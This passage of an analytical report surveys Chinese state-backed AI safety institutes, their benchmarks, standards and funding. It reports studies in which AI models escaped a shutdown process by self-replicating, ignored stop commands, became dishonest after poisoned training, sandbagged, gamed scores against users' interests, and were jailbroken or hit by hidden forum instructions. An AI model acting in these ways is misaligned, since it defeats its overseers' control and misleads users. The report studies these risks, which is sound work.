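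Agents were an obvious priority that spring because of OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in China. The industry ministry warned about it through its vulnerability database in early February, and the cybersecurity emergency team issued its own warning in mid-March. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which drew more than a million views on one social network. TC260 soon drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing the software.

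Researchers also reacted quickly. Tsinghua University and Ant Group proposed a five-layer security framework for OpenClaw, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute, apparently another name for Beijing-AISI, produced a tool for auditing its security. They may have been responding more to the software's popularity than to the official warnings. Either way, they had existing software to test and many people who wanted the results, whereas researchers studying systems that haven't been built yet have neither.

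TC260's later report on agents identifies 11 threats to how agents perceive, plan, remember and act. It proposes eight standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one or two years. AI Safety in China expects a basic security framework to come first. The testing standard, which would create more work for researchers, may take longer.

Zhou's position could bring his laboratory's frontier research into national standards. The standards work could also shape the laboratory's research, since a working group that needs a guardrail standard this year will naturally turn to its chair's researchers. The laboratory also builds models that the standards may cover, so it has a commercial interest in what they require. Concordia AI, which specialises in frontier risks, has joined the group as well, so its newsletter's account of the group is a participant's.

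### What CAICT tests

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank and a major state tester, can write a benchmark, invite companies to take part and publish the results without waiting for a national standard. The risks it chooses to test show which ones it considers ready to measure.

Its first AI safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. It also included items on an "inclination for anti-humanity" and an "appeal for power", as ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* translates them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates the second as "appeals for rights", which means something rather different. The survey describes both as tests of a model's output, so a developer could probably pass them by training the model to deny such wishes, and the tests would not show what the model would do with access to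 a server.

The results CAICT published in 2025 were narrower. An update in May covered only hallucination (made-up or inaccurate answers), and Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, concluded that the benchmark had shrunk. He corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* after finding detailed tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu.

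Those tests dealt with a frontier risk. According to Concordia AI, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of advanced prompt attacks. CAICT rated two of the 15 models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. These alarming results give researchers a clear task, to make coding models refuse such requests while remaining useful to ordinary programmers.

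In its November 2025 report, CAICT ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are likely but relatively mild. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence is a medium-to-low priority because, though it would be extremely severe, it seems unlikely soon and the technology is immature. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

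This ranking gives a lot of weight to likelihood. Suppose, for illustration, that a data leak has an even chance of happening and would cost 100 million yuan, while a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would cost 10 trillion. The expected loss is 50 million yuan from the leak and 1 billion from the catastrophe, so ranking by expected loss would put the catastrophe first. Nobody has a reliable probability for loss of control, which is a fair reason to be wary of this calculation. But research takes time, and an institute that waits until the danger is likely may start too late.

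Less than three months after that report, on 10 February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. It added a category for frontier safety, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. Another new category covers particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport, and a third covers emerging applications, namely agents and the platforms that run them.

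Of the three, CAICT had published results only for agents by spring 2026. It found that agents running on users' devices rarely produced harmful content, but that many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks reliably. *AI Safety in China #26* found that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark and that the timetable for the full range of frontier tests was unclear. The examples Ding picked from the announcement include coding models, AI smartphones and automated safety tests for agents, but none concerns deception or loss of control.

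The frameworks name every risk in the table below. Far fewer had reached the national standard for generative AI or CAICT's published results.

| Risk | In the generative AI standard | CAICT results by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | Yes | Since 2024 |
| Hallucination | Partly, as inaccurate answers in sensitive services | 2025 |
| Help with writing attack code | No | 2025, for coding models |
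| Unsafe actions by agents | No, but TC260 has proposed separate standards | Early 2026, for agents on devices |
| Deception and loss of control | No | Related questions in 2024; none known for the new category |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | No | None known |

An institute that wants to work on the topics in the last two rows can cite official documents in support, but it can't yet offer to help developers pass an official test.

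### Why companies take part

Companies take CAICT's tests partly because they can show customers their scores as proof of quality, a commercial incentive that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* considers important. In the 2026 round, companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publishes the results. The AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT manages, brings together companies and universities and helps CAICT recruit participants.

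Companies risk little by taking part, because CAICT has mostly published results without naming the models. A firm can advertise its certificate if the result is good and quietly fix the model if it is bad. This anonymity probably gets more companies to take part, but it also weakens the pressure to improve. A hospital choosing a coding model could learn from the 2025 results that two of the 15 models were high risk, but not which two.

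Customers' interests also influence which tests are worth taking. The hospital clearly benefits from a low hallucination rate, but it is unlikely to pay more for a model that has passed a test of whether it would resist shutdown. A voluntary frontier test might therefore attract few companies unless regulators, insurers or foreign governments asked for the results. CAICT can still test open-weight models, because it can download them and run the tests without the developer's help.

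### Political requirements inside the tests

CAICT acknowledged in a November 2025 report that Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks use similar methods but test different subjects. Foreign benchmarks tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's own platform scores "public order and morality" together with gender bias and violent content. TC260's 2024 requirements also mix political tests with others. A model's single safety score on such a test could rise because the model had become either less biased or more obedient to the censors.

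The third framework mixes these aims too. It describes attacks that bypass a model's guardrails as a way to make the model output illegal information, which in China includes banned political speech. Its section on inherent risks also covers foreign export controls that could cut off chip supplies.

Political content in the tests could hinder Zhou's plan for international recognition of their results, because foreign evaluators have little use for that content. Chinese institutes that want this recognition therefore have a reason to keep frontier tests separate from content tests.

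The two kinds of testing may conflict more directly when models reason in writing before they answer. CAICT and Ant Group examined the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6 percent of it involved sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". Developers could respond by training the model to keep such material out of its reasoning. Safety researchers read that reasoning for signs that a model is planning to deceive someone, and a model trained to write only acceptable thoughts may be harder to catch. CAICT's finding doesn't show that any developer has trained a model this way.

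## Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety research

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested whether models deceive their evaluators and whether they copy themselves to other machines, two dangers that the national standard for generative AI leaves out. It also trains large models, advises companies on safety and helps write standards, so it faces all the pressures on hybrid institutes. It has published enough for outsiders to follow what it chose to study.

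### Money, partners and mission

Shanghai's municipal government funds the laboratory. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* adds that the central government may also contribute, if unofficial claims about the laboratory's national status are right. The total budget is unconfirmed. The report by He on the 2020 launch mentions more than 30 billion yuan, but that figure was the value of investment deals at the same ceremony, including eight AI funds and 36 industrial projects.

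The laboratory's stated aims are to support China's AI industry and to become a "globally renowned source of original AI theories and technologies". Safety is not its stated focus. Its directors have come from industry. Tang Xiao'ou, who ran it until his death in late 2023, founded SenseTime, a computer vision company that the United States has sanctioned over surveillance in Xinjiang. Zhou Bowen took over in July 2024. According to MERICS, he had been chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then director of AI research at JD.com, an online retailer.

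Much of the laboratory's contact with companies on safety takes place in a working group on safety evaluation, which it leads. The group belongs to the China Cyberspace Security Association, an industry body that the internet regulator manages. Members include Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group and SenseTime, as well as BAAI and several universities. The laboratory also gives companies safety guidance and runs safety lectures at a Shanghai incubator for model developers.

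The working group's standards include a guide to evaluating multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The guide lists the laboratory among its drafters under the name Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center. The same name appears among the drafters of the national standard for the generative AI filing, so the laboratory probably helped write the tests that chatbot providers have to pass.

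The laboratory also has some say over other people's research. In April 2025 it and Shanghai's science commission jointly invited applications for grants in basic research on large models. The first three topics in *关于发布 2025 年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025) are all about capability: robots that teach themselves new skills, models that evolve on their own, and better reasoning for science. The first two topics each offered at most two grants of 500,000 yuan.

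In *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文*, an interview by Fan and Jiang (2026), the laboratory's director, Zhou, says that committees led by young researchers choose the directions in each field, allocate resources and judge results. He says a separate centre gives computing power and staff to risky ideas without requiring a long application, and counts proof that an idea doesn't work as a success. If his account is accurate, a safety researcher there can start a project without first finding a customer, although the funding rules for new-type institutions do little to encourage this.

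### From forbidden answers to weapons

OpenCompass, the laboratory's most widely used evaluation tool, mostly measures capability. Online since July 2023, it runs models through existing benchmarks, scores them in a standard way and ranks the results. In late 2024, its GitHub page had more than ten times as many stars (user bookmarks) as that of BAAI's FlagEval.

By then OpenCompass included six safety benchmarks, covering truthfulness, bias about characteristics such as race and age, toxic comments, and resistance to inputs designed to confuse a model. One measured how well a model detects toxic comments, rather than whether it writes them. None of the six documented benchmarks concerned weapons or loss of control.

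The laboratory's own first benchmarks covered similar subjects. MM-SafetyBench, from November 2023, tests whether adding an image makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. It found that models were more likely to answer a question such as how to make a bomb when it came with a related image, such as a photograph of a bomb, than with an unrelated one. Its 13 harmful scenarios came from a paper based on OpenAI's usage policy, so the benchmark measured misuse by people.

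FLAMES, whose current version was published in May 2024, is a Chinese-language test of whether a model's answers fit five kinds of values: fairness, safety, morality, data protection and legality. Morality includes traditional Chinese values such as harmony, benevolence and courtesy. The safety category penalises models that present themselves as human or self-aware, but like CAICT's questions about an "appeal for power", it tests only what a model says.

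FLAMES is difficult both for the models being tested and for the models that grade them. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports that when the laboratory later used FLAMES items to test such graders, GPT-4o scored 68 and a large Qwen model scored 67. GPT-4o scored 92 on another benchmark in the same comparison. An institute that relies on automatic grading to evaluate models' values could therefore mistake the grader's errors for the model's.

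Severe risks first appear in the lab's research in January 2024, in *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond*, a survey of multimodal models that separates "toxicity" from "extreme risk". To test for extreme risk, the researchers asked models to help synthesise harmful compounds, predict formulas for substances that mimic controlled drugs, and write hacking tools for known vulnerabilities. They sometimes drew the line between harmful and harmless oddly. For example, they marked one answer about diagnosing sexually transmitted diseases as toxic because of a phrase about sex.

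SALAD-Bench, from June 2024, includes weapons and cyberattacks in a much larger set of questions across six areas of harm. It also measures attacks and defences, so a developer can check whether a filter that blocks a plain request for malware still blocks the request when it is disguised. PsySafe, released two months later, gives AI agents "dark" personality traits and examines how groups of them behave, including whether they deceive or exploit. Qiao Yu, an assistant director, said the laboratory's next safety evaluations would start from this work.

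Within about a year, the laboratory's safety research had shifted from the answers models are forbidden to give toward dangerous capabilities and the behaviour of agents. This shift was well under way before Zhou arrived.

### Red lines and yellow lines

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. On a page of the same name, the laboratory's safety team, AI45Lab, divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. The team describes loss of control as either passive, when people gradually stop overseeing AI systems, or active, when the systems undermine human control.

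The framework bases its thresholds on three aspects of a possible disaster: where the model is deployed, who or what poses the threat, and which of the model's abilities makes it possible. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to it. If the red line were an attack that shut down a city's power, a yellow line might be a gang without technical skills using an agent with internet access to break into a defended server.

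A model that crosses neither line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it and continue to monitor it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and restricted release. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should stop development or release until the risk is under control.

Shanghai AI Laboratory published the first results the same month in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). None of the 18 models tested crossed a red line. The table compares those results with a February 2026 update under the same title (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models in several areas.

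| Risk | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green | Best score 0.335 out of 1 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow could not be ruled out for most models | Not updated |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Opinions shifted in 82 to 99 percent of attempts |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A little bad training data caused dishonesty on unrelated subjects |
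| Uncontrolled AI research | All green | Agents picked up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Best model escaped shutdown in 70 percent of runs |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | Not updated |

The first report was a large step for China, where researchers had done little work on strategic deception or weapons. AI Frontiers reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the risks the laboratory studied and its methods converging with those in Britain and the United States, though work in those countries was far more mature. The laboratory used Inspect, the British AI safety institute's testing software.

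Both reports are weakest on biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 team could not confidently place most models in the green or yellow zone, and the update did not cover the subject. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in some areas they lack studies of how much a model helps a person and rely on benchmark scores instead, which is a serious gap when assessing weapons risks.

The laboratory develops its own models, but neither report lists any of them among those tested. The framework would be a stronger commitment if it required the laboratory to apply the yellow zone's restrictions to its own models.

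### What the update found

The update tests cyberattacks by giving an AI agent five tries at each of 32 targets. Single vulnerable machines count for 20 percent of the score, networks that may mix safe and vulnerable machines for 30 percent, multi-stage attacks for 30 percent, and targets behind a firewall for 20 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, breaking into 59 percent of the single machines but scoring only 13 percent on the multi-stage attacks. No model completed the longest of these attacks.

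The report contradicts itself about firewalls. The text says that no model got past one and calls this a "clear capability ceiling", but in the table, Claude, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 each got past one firewall target in three. The reassuring claim in the text is probably the mistake, because the totals add up only if those successes are counted. Without them, Claude's total would be about 0.27 instead of 0.335. AI45Lab's web summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, repeats both versions.

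In the self-replication test, a model runs as a service on a group of linked computers and has instructions to keep the service available. A background process keeps shutting copies down. Many models responded by starting more copies in the same place, where the process removed those too. To succeed, a model had to set up a separate service that the process could not reach. Of the 21 older model versions tested in the 2025 report, 14 never did this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70 percent of runs without its extended thinking mode and 40 percent with it.

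The researchers describe this as survival behaviour, but they had told the model that its main job was to stay available, so it was arguably following instructions when it escaped. The test is good evidence that some models can copy themselves and will do so without human approval, but much weaker evidence that they have a drive to survive. Showing such a drive would require a model to copy itself when its instructions gave it no reason to.

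Other experiments tested how a safe model can become unsafe. Training on data with only 1 to 5 percent bad examples made a model dishonest about unrelated subjects, and cleaning the data helped only partly. Agents that learned from their past tasks picked up shortcuts that raised their scores but went against users' interests, and reminders to be safe gave superficial protection. In 2025, the laboratory was inviting other researchers to develop models that evolve on their own, the same general ability that creates this hazard.

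A more encouraging result came from Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents. Agents running on the OpenClaw software read posts there and could rewrite the file that describes their character. When the researchers gave one rewritten file to four models, the models followed fewer hidden instructions. The share of successful attacks on one Qwen model fell from 53 to 33 percent. However, Moltbook had many posts about security, so agents reading a different forum might learn worse behavior.

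The update also tests remedies. In one, an attacking agent and a defending agent take turns, and the defender's success in fixing vulnerabilities rose by more than 30 percent. Another trains models to resist persuasion, and it reduced the average shift in a small Qwen model's opinions by 62 percent. Companies could use both, especially the first, because it repairs their software.

### Training a safer model

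With SafeWork-R1, also from July 2025, the laboratory tried to build safety into a model during training. At a forum the laboratory ran a year later, Gao Xinbo, the president of Xidian University, gave a reason for this approach. He said that guardrails added from outside fail once a model can find their blind spots and deceive strategically (Long and Wang 2026, *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*).

The team built SafeWork-R1 from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles text and images. They first trained it on examples of long reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earn high scores. Later stages discouraged needlessly long reasoning and taught the model to check outside sources. Separate models scored the answers for safety, values and knowledge. The safety grader could mark an answer as an unnecessary refusal, so SafeWork-R1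 could not do well by refusing everything.

The resulting model scored an average of 46.54 percent higher than the original on safety benchmarks. It also gained 13.45 percent across seven general benchmarks, including mathematics and science, and the laboratory reports better safety scores than GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. These are good results for a method that many people expect to reduce a model's abilities.

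The team uses "safety" as an umbrella term that includes values and trustworthiness, but the benchmarks measure something narrower. Of the four safety benchmarks the team highlights, MM-SafetyBench and FLAMES are the laboratory's own. The team also matched the risk categories in its training data to those in its evaluation benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from training for the tests. In the paper's main example, the model answers a question about balance on a snowboard and adds advice about helmets and urban hazards. This shows attention to the user's physical safety, but not how the model would behave if it were trying to hide something.

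### The 45-degree line

Zhou set out the idea behind this work in his first speech as director, at the 2024 World AI Conference. He argued that safety technology had fallen behind capability and that investment should shift toward safety. He compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear fusion and called safety a global public good.

He calls this goal the AI-45° Law: on a graph of capability against safety, progress should follow the diagonal. The laboratory and Tsinghua University developed the idea in a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang et al., 2024). According to *R²AI* (2025), short departures from the line are tolerable, but staying below it raises the risk of catastrophe, and rising above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation".

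Most safety advocates would accept the first warning and dispute the second. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, has drawn a similar graph but recommends keeping safeguards sufficiently ahead of capabilities. A margin above the diagonal is a sensible precaution if researchers cannot measure a danger precisely, but Zhou treats too large a margin as a drawback.

The line also needs a common scale for capability and safety, which doesn't exist. SafeWork-R1 scored 70.9 percent on MMMU, a general benchmark. If that score measures capability and its 92.0 percent on MM-SafetyBench measures safety, the model sits well above the diagonal. If its 65.3 percent on FLAMES is used for safety instead, the model sits below it. The law is useful as a slogan for getting a laboratory to fund both kinds of work, but it cannot establish whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

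Zhou's plan for safety has three stages. The first, "approximate alignment", covers today's methods, such as training on human feedback. The second is the ability to intervene in a model's inner workings. The third is a "reflectable" AI that can reason about causes and alternatives, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the research methods for this stage as unclear.

By July 2026 Zhou preferred to compare AI to climbing a mountain. He told Fan and Jiang that people used to see development and safety as a tug-of-war, but a climber has to secure each foothold and can't stop moving for the sake of safety. He also compared AI to a tiger cub that might turn on people once it has grown. In the same interview he praised the government for its consistent strategy of coordinating development with *anquan*. His argument suits that strategy well, and a director who presents safety as part of progress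 will find it easier to work with a sponsor that wants an AI industry.

### Why the laboratory does both

The laboratory's mission partly explains its mix of research. It aims to produce original theory, which leaves room for research without a buyer, and to support industry, which gives it a reason to build benchmarks. But other institutes have similar missions, and the mission doesn't explain why the laboratory would study self-replication rather than, say, better chips.

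The laboratory's tests on weapons and hacking predate Zhou's arrival as director, so he expanded an existing line of safety research. But its boldest work came after he arrived. Within thirteen months it had the 45-degree law, the framework and SafeWork-R1, and Zhou also co-wrote the 2026 update. Safety has not displaced the laboratory's other research. In July 2026 he was promoting a new platform for scientific discovery, and his keynote at the laboratory's own forum on science and safety focused on how AI's success rate had risen sharply in programming but stayed at 3 percent in complete scientific projects.

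The state's public documents on the subject mostly came after the laboratory's work, though officials may have requested that work privately. The laboratory was testing whether models would help with harmful compounds in January 2024, eight months before TC260 published its first framework. The laboratory's framework appeared two months before TC260's second, which the Carnegie Endowment considers perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgement that training gives models knowledge useful for weapons. This order of publication is at least as consistent with researchers influencing the state as with the state influencing researchers. The two have been harder to separate since 2026, when Zhou became chair of the national standards group on AI safety.

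As an explanation, international standing fits the 2025 framework best. The laboratory published the results in English, used British software and tested American models alongside Chinese ones. Zhou now sits on the steering committee of a report on safety research priorities with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known scientists (Casper and Mindermann, 2026, *Singapore Consensus 2026*). The members serve as individuals, but the laboratory surely benefits. The explanation fits FLAMES poorly, because few foreign scientists need a Chinese test of courtesy and benevolence.

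Compliance more easily explains FLAMES and the laboratory's work on standards. The tools also overlap. The safety team offers a free toolkit, DeepSafe, with more than 25 sets of test data, including benchmarks it used for the framework. Once the software exists, adding a test for deception to one for prohibited content takes relatively little work. In the multitask model's terms, work on one task makes the other easier. But designing the self-replication experiment took real effort, and no Chinese rule requires a provider to run it.

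Most likely, industry and regulators gave the laboratory reasons to build a testing operation, its researchers extended it to severe risks, and Zhou and the prospect of foreign recognition made that part much bigger. This is an inference from dates and subjects, and it leaves open how much the hybrid form matters. In November 2026 Concordia AI produced a similar framework with Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) for models that anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI. A willing partner with the right expertise may therefore matter more than who owns the laboratory. But the laboratory's February update lists only its own researchers as authors and acknowledges Concordia AI's earlier collaboration, so by then the laboratory could continue the work without its partner.

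The laboratory's internal accounts would be the first place to look for better evidence. If the share of staff and computing power devoted to severe risks rose sharply after July 2024, that would support the director's influence, especially if it fell again under a successor. Dated requests from ministries would support state demand. Contracts would show whether customers pay for the tests, and later standards would show whether the laboratory had helped make a new kind of compliance work possible.

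It is harder to tell whether the laboratory is motivated by international standing, because a laboratory that cares about preventing catastrophe and one that wants to appear to care will publish many of the same papers. Their behavior should differ when safety conflicts with their other goals and outsiders can't see what they do. The best evidence would be the laboratory's records of tests on its own unreleased models, including whether a yellow result ever delayed a release.

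## Safety research at the Beijing institutes and other Chinese state-backed labs

Shanghai AI Laboratory's research may owe more to its director and its staff's skills than to its hybrid form. That would be consistent with how much safety work varies among institutes with the same kind of backing. BAAI is best known among safety researchers for bringing scientists together. Beijing-AISI tests models for risks ranging from insults to self-replication. Peng Cheng Laboratory has published a few safety papers, and Zhejiang Lab has no known safety research.

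### BAAI as a laboratory and a host

BAAI trains large models and evaluates other developers' models on its FlagEval platform. Two of its senior figures, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, have voiced concern about extreme risks from AI, but as of 2024, most of FlagEval's safety tests had more to do with compliance than with those risks.

Those risks get more attention at BAAI's events. Its annual conferences in 2023 and 2024 each included a forum on AI safety, where Chinese scientists spoke alongside foreign researchers such as Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. A laboratory can take up a subject this way with little effort, since the conference would happen anyway and nobody has to leave another project for long.

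BAAI also co-hosted a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series mainly between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in Oxford in October 2023. At the next meeting, which BAAI co-hosted in Beijing in 2024, participants discussed "catastrophic or even existential risks" from misuse and loss of control. Meetings in Venice, Shanghai and London followed. In London, in April 2026, the scientists warned that groups with limited technical skills could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR. The Safe AI Forum and an Oxford University institute hosted the London meeting, so the series can continue without BAAI.

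*Chinese AISI Counterparts* concluded in 2024 that BAAI's most significant contribution to AI safety was probably promoting international cooperation. It recommended that foreign governments work with BAAI on cooperation, and with Shanghai AI Laboratory on both cooperation and technical research. The judgment about BAAI's contribution is plausible, but the survey was written to help foreign safety institutes find partners, so it was likely to notice international meetings. The effects of a meeting are also harder to check than the results of a benchmark, which anyone can rerun, because nobody knows what the scientists who met in Beijing would have worked on otherwise.

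In May 2026 BAAI released FlagSafe, a model security platform that covers attacks on models, defences against those attacks, and "white box" research, which usually means examining a model's inner workings. The white-box part could matter most for severe risks, because a deceptive model may give acceptable answers that don't match its internal states. A company that only needs to block forbidden answers has less use for it.

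FlagSafe brings together research projects from BAAI and at least six other institutions, including Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026). It is therefore partly another result of BAAI's ability to convene people. It is unclear how much of the research BAAI's own staff did. BAAI has probably still contributed more to safety by convening people than through laboratory work, but the evidence for this is much better up to 2024 than after it.

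### An institute founded for safety

Beijing-AISI is the closest thing to a test of whether a safety mandate changes what a hybrid institute studies. Its mandate is broader than its name suggests. According to the Beijing Normal University website, the institute is supposed to connect safety research with companies' self-regulation and government oversight, and to study long-term risks. In its own profile, Beijing-AISI lists risk monitoring, evaluations, safeguards, ethics and governance, and says it is working with partners to build "Safe AI Foundational Models". Most of these tasks could help a company or an official this year, so a city can found a safety institute without making frontier risk research its purpose.

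The institute gets at least some of its money from the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, which supervises it. In their main 2026 paper, the institute's researchers thank the bureau for support through a project called the Large Language Model Safety Evaluation and Defense Service Platform. They also thank the city's science commission and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The amounts are not public, and neither is the institute's base funding, if it has any.

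The project's name suggests that the bureau wanted a service for people who build or use language models, but the researchers also used its support to test for self-replication and power-seeking. The bureau may have asked for those tests or left the details to the researchers. Either way, funding for a practical testing service did not limit them to content safety.

The institute's early papers were mostly about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Jailbreak Antidote describes a defence that adjusts about 5 percent of a model's internal states as it answers. This lets an operator make the model more cautious or more helpful without retraining it or slowing it down. The team tested the method on nine models against ten kinds of attack. Another paper describes an attack that gives a model a demanding task, such as decoding a message with a character map, so that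 its safeguards fail to activate. Both papers could serve compliance or frontier risk research, since the same jailbreak might produce a banned political opinion or instructions for a weapon. A third paper, StressPrompt, is harder to assign to either field. It found that models perform best under moderate stress, as people are thought to.

These papers provide little evidence about the effect of the mandate, because most of the work was probably finished before the institute opened. The institute launched in September 2024, according to DigiChina. StressPrompt appeared at the 2025 AAAI conference, which had a submission deadline in August 2024, and Jailbreak Antidote appeared at ICLR 2025, which had a deadline at the start of October 2024.

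Beijing-AISI also brings together people from different institutions. Its dean, Yi Zeng, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), and someone from BAAI contributed to it. The two also launched a research network on AI governance in 2025, according to the Liu Chao Lab, a partner laboratory at Beijing Normal University.

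A year later they and Qiao Qian of Renmin University led a second report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which Beijing-AISI staff helped write. The report uses 22 indicators to assess how prepared 24 countries are for frontier AI risks. Most of the countries have set up institutions, but fewer than 30 percent have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

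The report calls misuse, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing risks, and says that the possible triggers of a catastrophe are not yet well understood. It still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. This criterion avoids the problem with CAICT's ranking, which put loss of control lower because its estimated likelihood was low. The contributors include employees of CAICT and people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, so the recommendation may reflect what a large group would accept rather than Beijing-AISI's own view. The report does not cover military uses of AI.

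### What ForesightSafety Bench tests

The institute's most substantial publication, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tests 22 models on 94 topics. The benchmark gives a rough idea of how an institute with a safety mandate divides its attention.

| Part of the benchmark | Topics |
|---|---|
| Harmful content, such as hate, privacy violations and false information | 30 |
| Problems in eight industries, such as finance and medicine | 24 |
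| Catastrophic and existential risks | 7 |
| Science | 7 |
| Robots | 7 |
| Social behaviour, such as flattery and deception | 7 |
| Environmental harm | 7 |
| Agents acting on their own | 5 |

Content and industry problems make up 57 percent of the topics. Frontier risks make up about 18 percent if they include catastrophic risks, agents, biology, chemistry and three kinds of deception (lying, hiding ability and pretending to share people's values). These percentages are based on the number of headings and don't measure the effort spent on each topic. For instance, the section on robots has 3,403 scenarios, while the institute's own set for social behaviour has 140.

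The benchmark is also linked to compliance because its new test items began as examples that researchers based partly on laws, regulations and industry standards. A model then produced variations, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The content section reuses existing collections, including Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench.

The models handled familiar risks much better than unfamiliar ones. When asked directly for harmful content, 17 of 18 models provided it less than 5 percent of the time. On catastrophic risks, the average rate of unsafe answers ranged from 12 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68 percent for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8. Tong and colleagues conclude that developers have trained their models against dangers that are already widely tested for, and that much of this training teaches models to avoid sensitive words rather than to evaluate what a request could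 lead to. If they are right, the market for content safety has produced models that are safe mainly against the risks customers check for.

That conclusion needs stronger evidence than the benchmark provides. GPT-4o, which is one of the 22 models, also grades the answers in the catastrophic section. The section consists of written scenarios and questions, so it measures a model's written answers about what it would do. Shanghai AI Laboratory's self-replication test is more convincing in this respect because the model had actual computers on which to copy itself.

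The test for hiding ability has a different weakness. In one version, the instructions tell the model that the user is on a free plan and should get worse answers as an incentive to upgrade. A model that answers badly is being dishonest, but on its operator's orders. Safety researchers worry more about a model that underperforms for reasons of its own, and this test could not distinguish the two cases.

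Some of the numbers are also odd. In the science section, 13 models each gave unsafe answers to between 23 and 29 percent of direct questions, and each failed more than half of the pharmacy questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of unsafe answers fell from 25 percent to 2 percent when the researchers added jailbreaks. The researchers suggest that ordinary scientific questions can accidentally work like jailbreaks. It seems at least as likely that many of the questions were harmless and the grader marked sensible answers as violations. A known jailbreak would then make a cautious model refuse everything.

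The paper also warns that power-seeking accelerates as models become more autonomous, but the experiment did not vary autonomy, and several newer models did better than their predecessors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unsafe answers to 97 percent of the questions on power-seeking and loss of control, while Gemini 3 Flash gave them to only 10 percent.

The most interesting result came from a test in which the researchers gave models long tasks with a strong incentive to finish, then told them to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 failed every time, even though it gave no unsafe answers about seeking power. A model can evidently give the right answers about human control and still handle a stop command badly, which a regulator relying on a bank of questions would miss.

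These flaws make the benchmark a poor guide to which model is most dangerous, but it is good evidence of what the institute wants to study. No Chinese rule requires chatbot providers to test whether a model stops when interrupted. The researchers wrote their own test because they could not find a standard one.

Beijing-AISI may soon have less routine testing to do, or more competition for it. In March 2026 the city opened a separate centre for testing the security of data and AI, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026). If companies go there for compliance tests, Beijing-AISI could spend more time on research into long-term risks, provided the city keeps funding it.

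### Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab

Peng Cheng Laboratory mainly provides computing power. It and Huawei lead the China Computing Net, a planned grid to link data centres and supercomputers and share their capacity. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, compares the grid to an electricity supply, because customers pay for what they use and don't need to know where it comes from. MERICS describes this kind of public service as central to the laboratory's mandate as a new-type institution. The grid can combine different kinds of chips, which helps Chinese developers cope with American export controls.

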